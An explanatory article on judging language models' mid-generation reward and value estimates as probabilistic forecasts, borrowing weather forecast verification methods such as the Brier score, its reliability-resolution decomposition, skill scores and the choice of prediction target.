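# Verifying mid-generation reward estimates in language models as probabilistic forecasts

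## What does it mean to forecast a response's reward before it is finished?

A mid-generation reward estimate predicts, while a language model is still writing a response, what score the finished response will earn. Developers use such estimates to steer the response as the model writes it, or to drop an unpromising attempt before it uses more computation. Each estimate is a forecast that can be judged once the response is finished and scored. Meteorologists have worked for more than a century on how to judge forecasts, which they call verification. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a World Meteorological Organization working group, defines the term as assessing a forecast's quality by comparing it with what actually occurred.

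### Prefixes, rollouts and value

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text. The base model is the model that proposes these tokens, without adjustment by any outside estimate. The first h tokens of an H-token response form a prefix, written y(1:h).

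A response receives its reward only after it is finished. For a maths question, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a letter or a piece of advice, the reward may be a number from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to grade text.

Suppose a model is asked how many notebooks a customer bought, given that pens cost 3 euros, notebooks cost 5 euros, and the customer paid 44 euros for 12 items. Halfway through, the response has set n as the number of notebooks and reached the equation 3(12 − n) + 5n = 44. The equation is correct, but the rest of the response may still go wrong. An analyst can estimate the chance of success by having the base model finish the response from this point many times and counting the correct answers. Each sampled completion is called a rollout. If 16 of 20 rollouts reach the correct answer of four notebooks,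 the estimated chance of success is 0.80.

If the next line expands the bracket correctly, to 36 − 3n, the chance might rise to 0.95. If it gives 36 − n, the algebra leads to two notebooks unless a later line corrects the slip, and the chance might drop to 0.20. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the earlier estimate of 0.80. If the base model expands the bracket correctly 80% of the time, the average chance after this line is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80.

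What the rollouts approximate is the value of the prefix, the true expected final reward when a stated model finishes the response:

V(y(1:h)) = E[ reward of y(1:H) | y(1:h) ]

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a conditional expectation of this form, though the reward it averages can be a transformed one. Other definitions are also in use. When the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines that probability relative to a particular language model. This is needed because a stronger model would recover from the bracket slip more often, so the same half-page of algebra would have a higher value if the stronger model were finishing it.

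### Where the estimates come from

Running rollouts at every point takes a lot of compute. Twenty rollouts after each step of a 40-step solution come to 800 completions for one response. Practical systems therefore rely on a value estimate, a prediction of the rollouts' results that takes less compute. Value estimates have four main sources.

Developers train a value model on rollouts collected in advance. In the usual recipe, as Rohatgi and colleagues describe it, training minimises the average squared difference between the model's output on a prefix and the final reward of the completed response. The mean is the number that minimises an average squared difference, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the output would converge on the true value, but finite samples and imperfect training leave errors.

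A process reward model scores partial responses, usually after each reasoning step, but the meaning of the score varies. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes the traditional labels as marking a step correct, neutral or incorrect, which may differ from whether the solution is on the right path. The pens-and-notebooks equation would be labelled correct, although its value is only 0.80. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), by contrast, defines the quantity being scored as the probability that the final answer is correct given the steps so far. Park and colleagues interpreted the normalised scores of existing process reward models as this probability, and found that the scores often overestimate the chance of success.

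A probe is a small predictor whose input is the base model's internal states, the arrays of numbers the model computes while processing the text. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) includes probes among several kinds of evidence for eventual success, along with simpler signals such as phrases of self-correction in the text.

An ordinary reward model learns to grade complete responses. Lambert describes the standard design as reading a prompt and a completion and giving one number at the last token. The model can also score an unfinished response, but nothing in its training makes that score a prediction of the final one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares intermediate scores with final scores and reports that the intermediate scores fall short of true conditional expectations, because the remaining error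 is correlated with the current score.

### What guided decoding does with an estimate

Guided decoding uses value estimates to change which tokens or partial responses are kept during generation. The most direct method reweights tokens. It multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the value estimate of the prefix that token would create, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. If we treat the two expansions of the bracket as single tokens, the correct one gets 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the incorrect one gets 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, which rescale to 0.95 and 0.05. If the values are exact and the reward is 0 or 1, reweighting at every token produces the base model's successful responses in their original proportions. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a more general form of this result.

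Pruning works on larger pieces of text, such as reasoning steps. In the version of beam search that Park and colleagues describe, the system holds K partial responses, extends each by one step in M different ways, scores all K × M results and keeps the K highest. Only the order of the scores affects which candidates are kept, so an estimator whose scores were all half the correct value would keep the same ones.

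Stopping, unlike pruning, depends on the estimate's actual value, because the system abandons a response when the estimate drops below a threshold such as 0.3. If the estimator gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.50, the system will abandon responses even though half of them would have succeeded. Choosing the number of attempts from the estimated chance of success also requires accurate values. An estimator can therefore rank responses well enough for pruning but be too inaccurate for stopping, and checking only its rankings would not reveal this.

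### The correspondence with weather forecasting

Each element of a weather forecast has a counterpart in the writing of a response.

| Term | Weather | Language model response |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Rain at a given station on Saturday | The finished response earns reward 1 |
| Issue time | Wednesday noon | Token h, when the estimator reads the prefix |
| Lead time | From Wednesday noon to Saturday | The H − h tokens still unwritten |
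| Observation | The rain gauge reading | The final grade |
| Base rate | How often it rains at that station at that time of year | The share of responses to a stated set of prompts that earn reward 1 |

Of the forecasting terms, lead time fits reward estimates least well. *Lead Time* (2020), an entry in the US National Weather Service's code registry, defines it as the duration from the forecast's reference time to the time of the phenomenon. A forecaster on Wednesday knows how far off Saturday is, but at token 200 of a response the remaining length is usually unknown, since the text may end at token 250 or continue to token 2,000. Analysts get around this by measuring backwards once the response is finished. Song and colleagues, for example, evaluate their estimates at fixed fractions of the response, such as 5%, 50% and 100%. This works for verification, but an estimate in live use cannot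 be adjusted for lead time because the response's final length is not yet known.

The base rate also needs care, because prompts vary widely in difficulty. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can inflate apparent skill. On a mixture of school arithmetic and olympiad problems, an estimator could beat the overall base rate just by telling the two kinds of problem apart, before the model has generated any of the response.

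A response receives a sequence of forecasts for one fixed event, like weather forecasts issued on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday for the same Saturday. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, set up their analysis of language model agents this way. (An agent here is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools.) They point out that the correct probability need not climb steadily, because it should fall after a harmful action and rise after a useful discovery.

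Five hundred responses with 40 estimates each provide 20,000 pairs of forecast and outcome, but only 500 outcomes, so treating the pairs as independent makes error bars much too narrow. Grouping forecasts by lead time helps, since each response can then contribute one forecast to each group, and it also shows how the errors vary with lead time. Meteorologists do this routinely. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), for example, plots forecast probabilities against observed frequencies separately for the first, second and third hour ahead.

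One difference between text and weather is that an analyst can continue a prefix as many times as the compute budget allows. Nobody can rerun the atmosphere from Wednesday noon a thousand times and count the wet Saturdays, so an 80% chance of rain can only be judged together with many other forecasts. For text, Raghu and colleagues describe the true probability as the frequency of success over many completions from the same point. If that probability is 0.80, 20 rollouts give a standard error of about 0.09 and 200 give about 0.03. That is precise enough to detect a large error in a single estimate, provided that the rollouts come from the model and sampling settings that the estimate is about.

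The other difference is that acting on the forecast changes the outcome, whereas Wednesday's weather bulletin does not affect Saturday's rain. In the pens-and-notebooks case, 0.80 was the correct forecast for the unguided base model. If guidance reweights only the bracket step and the base model then finishes alone, the chance of success becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.91. An analyst who compared the forecast with the guided outcomes would wrongly conclude that the estimator was too pessimistic. Stopping causes a worse problem, because an abandoned response has no outcome to compare with the forecast. Raghu and colleagues extend their scores to unfinished runs, but only when the cut-off does not depend on how the run was going, as with a fixed limit on steps. They state that this assumption does not hold when a monitor halts a run because it looks likely to fail.

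### A short history of both sides

Forecast verification is much older than reward estimation for language models. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of a set of experimental tornado forecasts for the United States had been correct. Tornadoes are so rare that always forecasting "no tornado" would also have scored very high, so the percentage was a poor measure of skill.

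In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score that now dominates the field, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Brier wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than their honest probability. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", but the form now usual for yes-or-no events counts only one of them, which halves the scores to 0.095 and 0.21. The modern skill score is based on the same kind of comparison with a constant forecast.

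Allan Murphy, who wrote the history of the Finley episode, did much to make scoring a way to diagnose forecasts' strengths and weaknesses. In 1973, Murphy split the Brier score into terms for reliability, resolution and the event's inherent uncertainty. In 1987, Murphy and Robert Winkler proposed a general framework for evaluating forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery cite that framework and credit meteorologists with much of the methodology. In a 1993 essay, Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches events, from its value, or how much it benefits someone making a decision. "Value" in this sense is different from the expected reward of a prefix.

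Guided decoding is much more recent. Yang and Klein (2021) and Mudgal and colleagues (2024) were among the first to reweight a language model's tokens using a learned prediction of how the text would turn out. Rohatgi and colleagues treat this kind of reweighting as a baseline and propose a method that can also erase tokens already generated.

The two lines of work have begun to overlap, but as of early December 2026 no published study appears to fully verify mid-generation reward estimates as forecasts. A full verification would measure reliability, resolution and skill over the base rate at separate lead times, test whether successive estimates are consistent with one another, and track what happens once decoding acts on them. Raghu and colleagues come closest. They score the entire sequence of forecasts, include a base-rate reference and cite Murphy's decomposition, but their main measure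 combines all the steps into one weighted total and covers only success or failure. Song and colleagues report Brier scores and rankings for reasoning prefixes. Park and colleagues measure Brier scores and calibration error on maths prefixes, with rollouts as the reference. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) do the same in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, whose estimator predicts a full distribution over the success probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) warns that a constant forecast of the base rate has a calibration error of zero, so calibration error alone cannot identify the better estimator.

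Related work also uses Murphy's terms. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the decomposition to language models' assessments of their own performance, but these are not forecasts from half-written responses. *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026) reports reliability and resolution for predictions of whether a robot's movement will succeed, and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) defines a Brier score over the course of a robot's run. The individual measurements are thus published findings, while the idea of treating a reward estimate as a weather forecast with a lead time, and applying meteorologists' methods on that basis, is derived from the definitions in both fields.

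## Which reward, and which way of finishing the response, is being predicted?

An analyst can check a value estimate only against a stated target, and methods for guided decoding use at least four. One is the expected reward when the base model finishes the response. Another is an exponentially weighted average of those rewards, which gives the best outcomes more weight. A third is the highest reward that any continuation could reach. A fourth, used by many process reward models, is whether the steps so far are correct. These quantities can differ widely for the same prefix, so an estimate may be reliable for one and badly wrong for another.

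Statisticians have long known that a forecast needs a stated target. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew how the prices were generated and gave the true mean each day, a second always forecast 5, and a third always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. But the constant 0.05 had the lowest absolute error by a small margin, and the constant 5 had the lowest error relative to the forecast. Absolute error is lowest on average when the forecast is the median rather than the mean, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that forecasters must know in advance either the scoring rule or the feature of the distribution they are to report.

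Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the same confusion has distorted comparisons of weather models' forecasts of record heat. AI models that give a single temperature usually estimate the mean of the possible temperatures, which smooths out extremes. Researchers had compared them with a single run of a physics-based model, which follows one possible course of the weather and can reach an extreme. When Wessel and colleagues compared probability forecasts from both kinds of model, the AI models did better. The best had a Brier score 24% better than the physics-based model's for record heat three days ahead.

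### Expected reward under a stated model

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains an estimator to predict the expected final reward when the base model completes the prefix. This is the value V(y(1:h)) defined earlier, which depends on which model finishes the response.

*V_0* (2026) illustrates this dependence with a problem about complex numbers. Two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, wrote equivalent, correct opening steps. The larger model then found a geometric argument and solved the problem, while the smaller one could not determine where a point lay and failed. However, one attempt by each model is not enough to measure either one's chance of success. An estimator that is reliable when one model finishes the response may not be reliable when another does. A model's expected reward also changes with further training, so *Unleashing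 Implicit Rewards* (2026) updates its estimator with rollouts from the latest version.

### Tilted and soft values

Developers who steer a model towards high rewards usually also want it to keep writing much as it did before, because large departures tend to damage its other abilities. KL regularisation builds this wish into the objective. The guided model maximises

expected reward − β × KL(guided model ‖ base model)

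The KL divergence measures how far the guided model's probabilities depart from the base model's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the guided model gives more probability to responses that the base model would rarely write. The number β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence. Increasing β keeps the guided model closer to the base model, even when departing further would yield more reward.

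This objective has an exact solution, which Rohatgi and colleagues take as the distribution to sample from. It multiplies the base model's probability for each complete response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.25, a response with reward 1 gets a weight of about 54.6, one with reward 0.5 gets 7.4, and one with reward 0 gets 1. The tilted value of a prefix is the average weight of its completions by the base model:

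tilted value = E[ exp(r/β) | y(1:h) ]

Guided decoding can use tilted values to reweight tokens. Multiplying the natural logarithm of a tilted value by β gives the soft value, which is on the same scale as the reward.

Suppose the base model always earns a reward of 0.5 from prefix A, but earns 0 or 1 with equal chance from prefix B. The tilted value of A is exp(2), or 7.39. The tilted value of B is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 54.6, or 27.8.

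| Target (β = 0.25) | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tilted value | 7.39 | 27.8 |
| Soft value | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Best reachable reward | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the soft value as the highest attainable expected reward after subtracting the KL penalty. From B, the best guided model succeeds about 98% of the time, and subtracting its KL penalty of 0.15 leaves 0.83. From A, every completion gets the same reward, so guidance can't increase it. The soft value also depends on β. For B, it is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.93 when β is 0.1. It approaches the mean reward as β grows and the best reachable reward as β shrinks towards zero.

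An estimator that gives 0.83 for B is therefore correct if its target is the soft value at β = 0.25. Comparing it with the average reward of B's rollouts, 0.50, would wrongly suggest a large overestimate. The estimate should instead be compared with β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the rollouts, where r is each rollout's reward. When β is small and high rewards are rare, a few rollouts dominate this average, so checking a soft value takes many more rollouts than checking a mean.

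For a reward of 0 or 1, a simpler weight is available, the reward itself. Failed responses then get weight 0 and successful ones weight 1, so the tilted value is

0 × P(failure) + 1 × P(success) = P(success)

In this case the tilted value is an ordinary probability forecast, and an analyst can verify it as one. With exponential weights, a prefix with success probability p has the tilted value 1 − p + p × exp(1/β), which puts prefixes in the same order as p but on a different scale. At β = 0.25, the prefix with the bracket slip, which had a 0.20 chance of success, has a soft value of 0.62. A system that abandons responses with a success probability below 0.3 would keep this one if it used the soft value as the probability.

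When rewards can take more than two values, the choice of target can also change which branch ranks higher. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, one branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 with a 5% chance and otherwise 0. The first branch has the higher mean (0.10 against 0.05), but at β = 0.1 the second has the higher soft value (0.70 against 0.10). They prove that, as β shrinks to zero, guidance by the mean always leads to the reward of 0.1, while guidance by the soft value reaches the reward of 1.

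In experiments on maths problems, the practical advantage of guiding by the soft value instead of the mean was mostly that the model stayed closer to the base model. With a Llama 3.1 base model of 8 billion parameters, soft-value guidance solved 46.7% of the harder problem set at a KL divergence of 8.69, while mean guidance solved 45.3% at a KL divergence of 26.8. The two estimators also differed in their training data and loss function, so the change of target may not account for the whole difference. The soft-value estimator predicts the full distribution of rewards under the base model, so one trained network can supply the soft value for any β.

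### An objection to values tied to the base model

The average reward over the base model's own completions may seem like the wrong target if guidance is meant to find the best response. Rashid and co-authors have developed this objection in two papers. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to prefixes. Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on pairs of prefixes cut from preferred and rejected responses. With unlimited data, comparing the PARGS scores of two prefixes gives the probability that a response starting with the first is preferred to one starting with the second in the preference data.

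The later paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), criticizes both PARGS and the expected reward that Mudgal and colleagues use. It proves that, even with unlimited training and a flexible enough estimator, a prefix that can lead to the best response may have a lower expected reward than one that cannot. In the example used as proof, the base model completes one prefix with the best response, which has reward 6, half the time and with a response that has reward −6 the other half. It always completes another prefix with a response that has reward 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the estimator prefers the prefix that can never reach 6. Rashid and colleagues argue that guidance is meant to improve on the base model, so its target should not depend on how that model tends to complete a response.

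They propose predicting the best reachable reward instead. They train the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, and prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough estimator, no prefix can outrank one that leads to the best response. On 100 summaries, their method averaged 2.05 under a separate reward model, against 1.56 for PARGS and 1.15 for guidance by expected reward. The methods also differ in architecture and training procedure, so this result does not show which target is better.

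The theorem is correct, but how much it matters depends on the aim. Rohatgi and colleagues treat guided generation as sampling from the tilted distribution, which balances reward against preserving the base model's variety and general ability. Such a sampler does not need the best response's prefix to rank first. In one of their examples, set here at 20 tokens that are each 0 or 1, every response beginning with 1 gets a reward of 1/512. A response beginning with 0 gets 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 1/512 after a first token of 1 and 1/1,024 after a first token of 0, so the opening that leads to the best response ranks lower, as in the theorem. Beam search discards that opening unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes at a time. A sampler that weights each token by its exact expected reward begins with 0 a third of the time and then always gets 1,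 so its average reward is at least 1/3. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better in other cases.

The soft value also weakens the objection. In the example with rewards of 6, −6 and 4, setting β to 1 gives soft values of 5.31 and 4, so the prefix that leads to the best response has the higher value. At β = 5 the soft values are 2.97 and 4, and the other prefix has the higher value. A reward r that the base model reaches with a small probability p contributes roughly r − β × log(1/p), so for any fixed β, the prefix that leads to the best response can still have the lower value if that response is improbable enough.

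The best reachable reward has a more serious drawback for verification, because rollouts can estimate an average but give only a lower bound on a maximum. If an estimator predicts 1 and a thousand rollouts earn 0, a successful continuation might still exist. In maths one nearly always does, since a continuation could restart the solution and reach the right answer, so almost every prefix would have a best reachable reward of 1.

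Some training labels instead use the best result from a few completions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes "hard" labels that count a step as correct if any of eight completions succeeds. When each completion has a 0.20 chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. An estimator that learned this target perfectly would predict 0.83, which is far too high as a forecast for a single completion.

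### Correctness of the steps so far

Hard labels are meant to capture whether the reasoning so far is right. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "process reward model" for a model that judges the current step, and call one that predicts eventual success a value model. An incorrect step can have a high value because the model tends to correct its mistakes, and a correct step does not guarantee success.

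Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how far the two targets diverge by comparing hard labels from rollouts with human judgements of individual steps. Across seven completing models, the labels matched the human judgements on only 61% to 67% of steps. They then used another language model to find rollouts that succeeded by correcting the step being labelled, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose for every completing model, to as much as 71%, which suggests that self-correction accounts for part of the gap.

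The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two estimators. Zhang and colleagues trained one estimator on 860,000 examples labelled by rollouts and another on 264,000 labelled by people. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, the human-labelled estimator scored 56.5 and the rollout-labelled one 40.1. The rollout-labelled estimator was slightly better at choosing the best of eight complete solutions, with 65.9% correct final answers against 64.9%. A process reward model that is unreliable as a forecast of success may therefore still be good at judging steps, so an analyst needs to know what its developers trained it to do.

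### The final score as an imperfect observation

Even when the target is clear, the final reward may not measure what people want. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* notes that the ideal target would be the expected true reward, but uses the reward model's own final score because nobody observes the true reward. On test pairs, the response labelled as better got the higher final score 84% to 94% of the time, across both the standard reward models and the paper's own versions.

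Meteorologists have the same difficulty with faulty instruments and indirect measurements. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, separate the hidden true value from the recorded one and warn that forecasts can rank differently depending on which is used to score them. Suppose a grader of maths answers fails 10% of correct answers and passes 10% of incorrect ones. A prefix with a true 0.80 chance of leading to a correct answer will then pass with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Judged against these grades, a forecast of 0.80 would look overconfident by 0.06, even though it is the correct probability of success, while a forecast of 0.74 would look perfectly reliable.

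Building on work by Christopher Ferro, Naveau and Bessac correct forecast scores so that their average is the same as if the forecasts had been scored against the true values. The correction requires a model of how recorded values differ from true ones. A laboratory can measure a thermometer's errors, but a reward model's errors may depend on the text in ways that nobody has measured. If the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of every flattering letter, an estimator that predicts 0.7 for flattering letters worth 0.5 will pass every check against the reward model's final scores. More rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated average.

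Detecting such an error requires a second source of observations. Wessel and colleagues verified their forecasts mainly against the starting conditions of a physics-based weather model, which are themselves an estimate of the actual weather, and then confirmed the results with weather station readings. For text, the equivalent would be careful human grades for a sample of finished responses, which an analyst could compare with both the reward model's scores and the forecasts of those scores.

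## How are reliability, resolution and sharpness measured at one lead time?

The simplest case to verify is a reward of 0 or 1, forecast at one point in each response, which the unguided base model then finishes. Suppose a model answers 100 maths prompts once each. Halfway through each response, an estimator forecasts the chance of success, giving 0.9 for 40 responses, 0.5 for another 40 and 0.2 for the remaining 20. The final grades are as follows.

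| Forecast | Responses | Succeeded | Failed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 46 | 54 | 0.46 |

These counts are invented. The formulas come from the forecasting literature, and applying them to half-written responses is a derivation.

In Murphy and Winkler's 1987 framework, verification is the study of the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. Here that distribution consists of the six counts of successes and failures in the first three rows. Every measure of forecast quality summarises those six counts and loses some detail.

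Each row shows the outcomes that followed a given forecast. When the estimator forecast 0.9, 70% of the responses succeeded. Each column shows the forecasts that came before a given outcome. Of the successes, 61% had a forecast of 0.9, compared with 22% of the failures. A common summary of the columns is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The AUC here is 0.74, and an estimator that couldn't tell successes from failures would score 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so it would still be 0.74 if the estimator had forecast 0.09, 0.05 and 0.02.

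### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score depends on the forecasts' values. A success with a forecast of 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a failure with the same forecast contributes 0.81. The average over all 100 responses is 0.220. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25.

Squaring the errors removes any incentive to exaggerate. If a response has a true chance q of success and the forecast is p, the expected score is

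q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters call a score with this property strictly proper. When the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25. Absolute error is not strictly proper. It averages 0.42 for the forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so selecting estimators by absolute error would favour overconfident ones. Another popular measure counts how often the forecast falls on the correct side of 0.5. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) classifies this measure as proper but not strictly proper, since it gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score.

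A score of 0.220 does not reveal what kind of errors the estimator made. Murphy's 1973 decomposition divides the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − o)²
- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Here nₖ of the N responses received the forecast fₖ, a fraction oₖ of them succeeded, and o is the base rate.

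The reliability term measures error, so lower is better, despite the name. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.022. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the base rate of 0.46, so higher is better. Here it is 0.4 × 0.24² + 0.4 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0504. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.022 − 0.0504 + 0.2484 = 0.220, which matches the score computed directly.

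In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the same terms by comparing three sets of forecasts. The estimator's original forecasts score 0.220. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its group, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7, 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.2 becomes 0.1, gives a perfectly recalibrated set that scores 0.198. Forecasting the base rate of 0.46 every time scores 0.2484. Reliability is the improvement from recalibrating (0.220 − 0.198), and resolution is the improvement of the recalibrated forecasts over the base rate (0.2484 − 0.198).

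Recalibrating and scoring on the same responses gives an optimistic result, because the corrections also fit the chance variation in those responses. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) therefore recommends learning the correction on separate data. Recalibration would achieve the score of 0.198 if the group success rates were known exactly.

### What recalibration leaves behind

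Even after perfect recalibration, every response in a group gets the same forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the remaining error into a part that a better estimator with the same input could remove and a part that no such estimator could. Weather forecasters can only approximate this division, but an analyst can estimate it for text by using rollouts.

Suppose rollouts show that, of the 40 responses with a forecast of 0.9, half have a true value of 0.95 and half have 0.45. The group average is still 0.70, so the recalibrated forecast of 0.70 is reliable, although it is wrong by 0.25 for every response. Grouping these responses together adds 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.025 to the score. If the responses within each of the other two groups all have the same true value, the original score of 0.220 consists of 0.022 that recalibration can remove, 0.025 that only an estimator able to tell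 the two halves apart can remove, and 0.173 from the randomness of the base model's sampling. In practice, sampling error in the rollouts would make the true values look more varied than they are, so the analyst would have to subtract its expected contribution from the second component.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of success against the forecast probability. The example has three points, at (0.9, 0.70), (0.5, 0.40) and (0.2, 0.10). Perfectly reliable forecasts would lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). All three points lie below it, so the estimator was overconfident at each forecast probability. The diagram usually comes with a small histogram showing how many responses each point represents.

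The diagram can also show which forecasts improved on the base rate of 0.46. A group's forecast gives a lower Brier score than the base rate would if the group's observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to 0.46. This is true for the groups with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2, but not for the 40 responses in the middle group, because their observed frequency of 0.40 is closer to 0.46 than to their forecast of 0.5.

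Small groups can be far from the diagonal by chance. If the forecasts of 0.5 were reliable, 16 or fewer successes out of 40 would still occur about 13% of the time. If the forecasts of 0.2 were reliable, two or fewer successes out of 20 would occur about 21% of the time. But if the forecasts of 0.9 were reliable, 28 or fewer successes out of 40 would occur less than 0.05% of the time. The data therefore give strong evidence of overconfidence at 0.9 and only weak evidence at 0.5 and 0.2. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this kind of comparison on the diagram with a consistency band, a region around the diagonal where most points would fall if the forecasts were reliable.

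Chance also inflates the reliability term. With the same three forecasts and group sizes, a perfectly reliable estimator would have an average reliability term of 0.005, not zero, so about a quarter of the measured 0.022 could be sampling noise.

### Skill depends on the reference forecast

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the outcomes were to predict. On a set of problems that the model solves 2% of the time, always forecasting 0.02 scores 0.0196, which looks far better than 0.220 but requires no ability to tell one response from another. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

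skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference forecast)

With the base rate as the reference, skill is 1 − 0.220/0.2484, or about 0.11. Perfect recalibration would raise it to about 0.20. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference, and a negative value is worse. *Forecast verification* cautions that the skill score is unstable in small samples, especially when successes are rare.

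Siegert argues that the overall base rate is often a poor reference, because the reference should be the forecast people would use if the system were unavailable. For weather with a trend or a seasonal pattern, that forecast would account for them. For a language model, the equivalent is its usual success rate on each prompt, which an analyst can measure with separate samples before the response begins.

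The choice of reference forecast can change whether the estimator appears to have skill. Suppose 50 of the 100 prompts have a success rate of 0.70 and the other 50 have 0.22, which again averages 0.46. Forecasting each prompt's own rate would score 0.191. Relative to this reference, the estimator's skill is −0.15, and it remains slightly negative (−0.04) even after perfect recalibration. The estimator would therefore be more accurate than the overall base rate but less accurate than a forecast that uses only each prompt's success rate and ignores the text of the responses.

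### Sharpness and resolution

A constant forecast of 0.46 has a reliability term of zero, because 46% of the responses succeed, but it also has zero resolution and zero skill. It cannot help a decoder choose between two partial responses, because both get the same forecast. In an example by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half the cases have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.1 chance. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly reliable, but its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for forecasts that match each case's true chance.

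Forecasts must therefore differ from one another to be useful, and sharpness measures how much they do. It can be measured simply by the forecasts' variance, which is 0.072 in the example. The variance does not depend on the outcomes, so an analyst can calculate it before any response is finished, but high sharpness does not imply a good forecast. An estimator that assigned 0.95 to a random half of the responses and 0.05 to the rest would be much sharper, with a variance of 0.2025. But if 23 of the 50 responses in each half succeeded, its resolution would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.4525, far worse than that of always forecasting the base rate.

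An estimator can also have good resolution without being sharp. If it gave the three groups forecasts of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, the groups would still succeed 70%, 40% and 10% of the time, so resolution would stay at 0.0504. The forecasts would greatly understate the differences between the groups, but recalibration could recover them.

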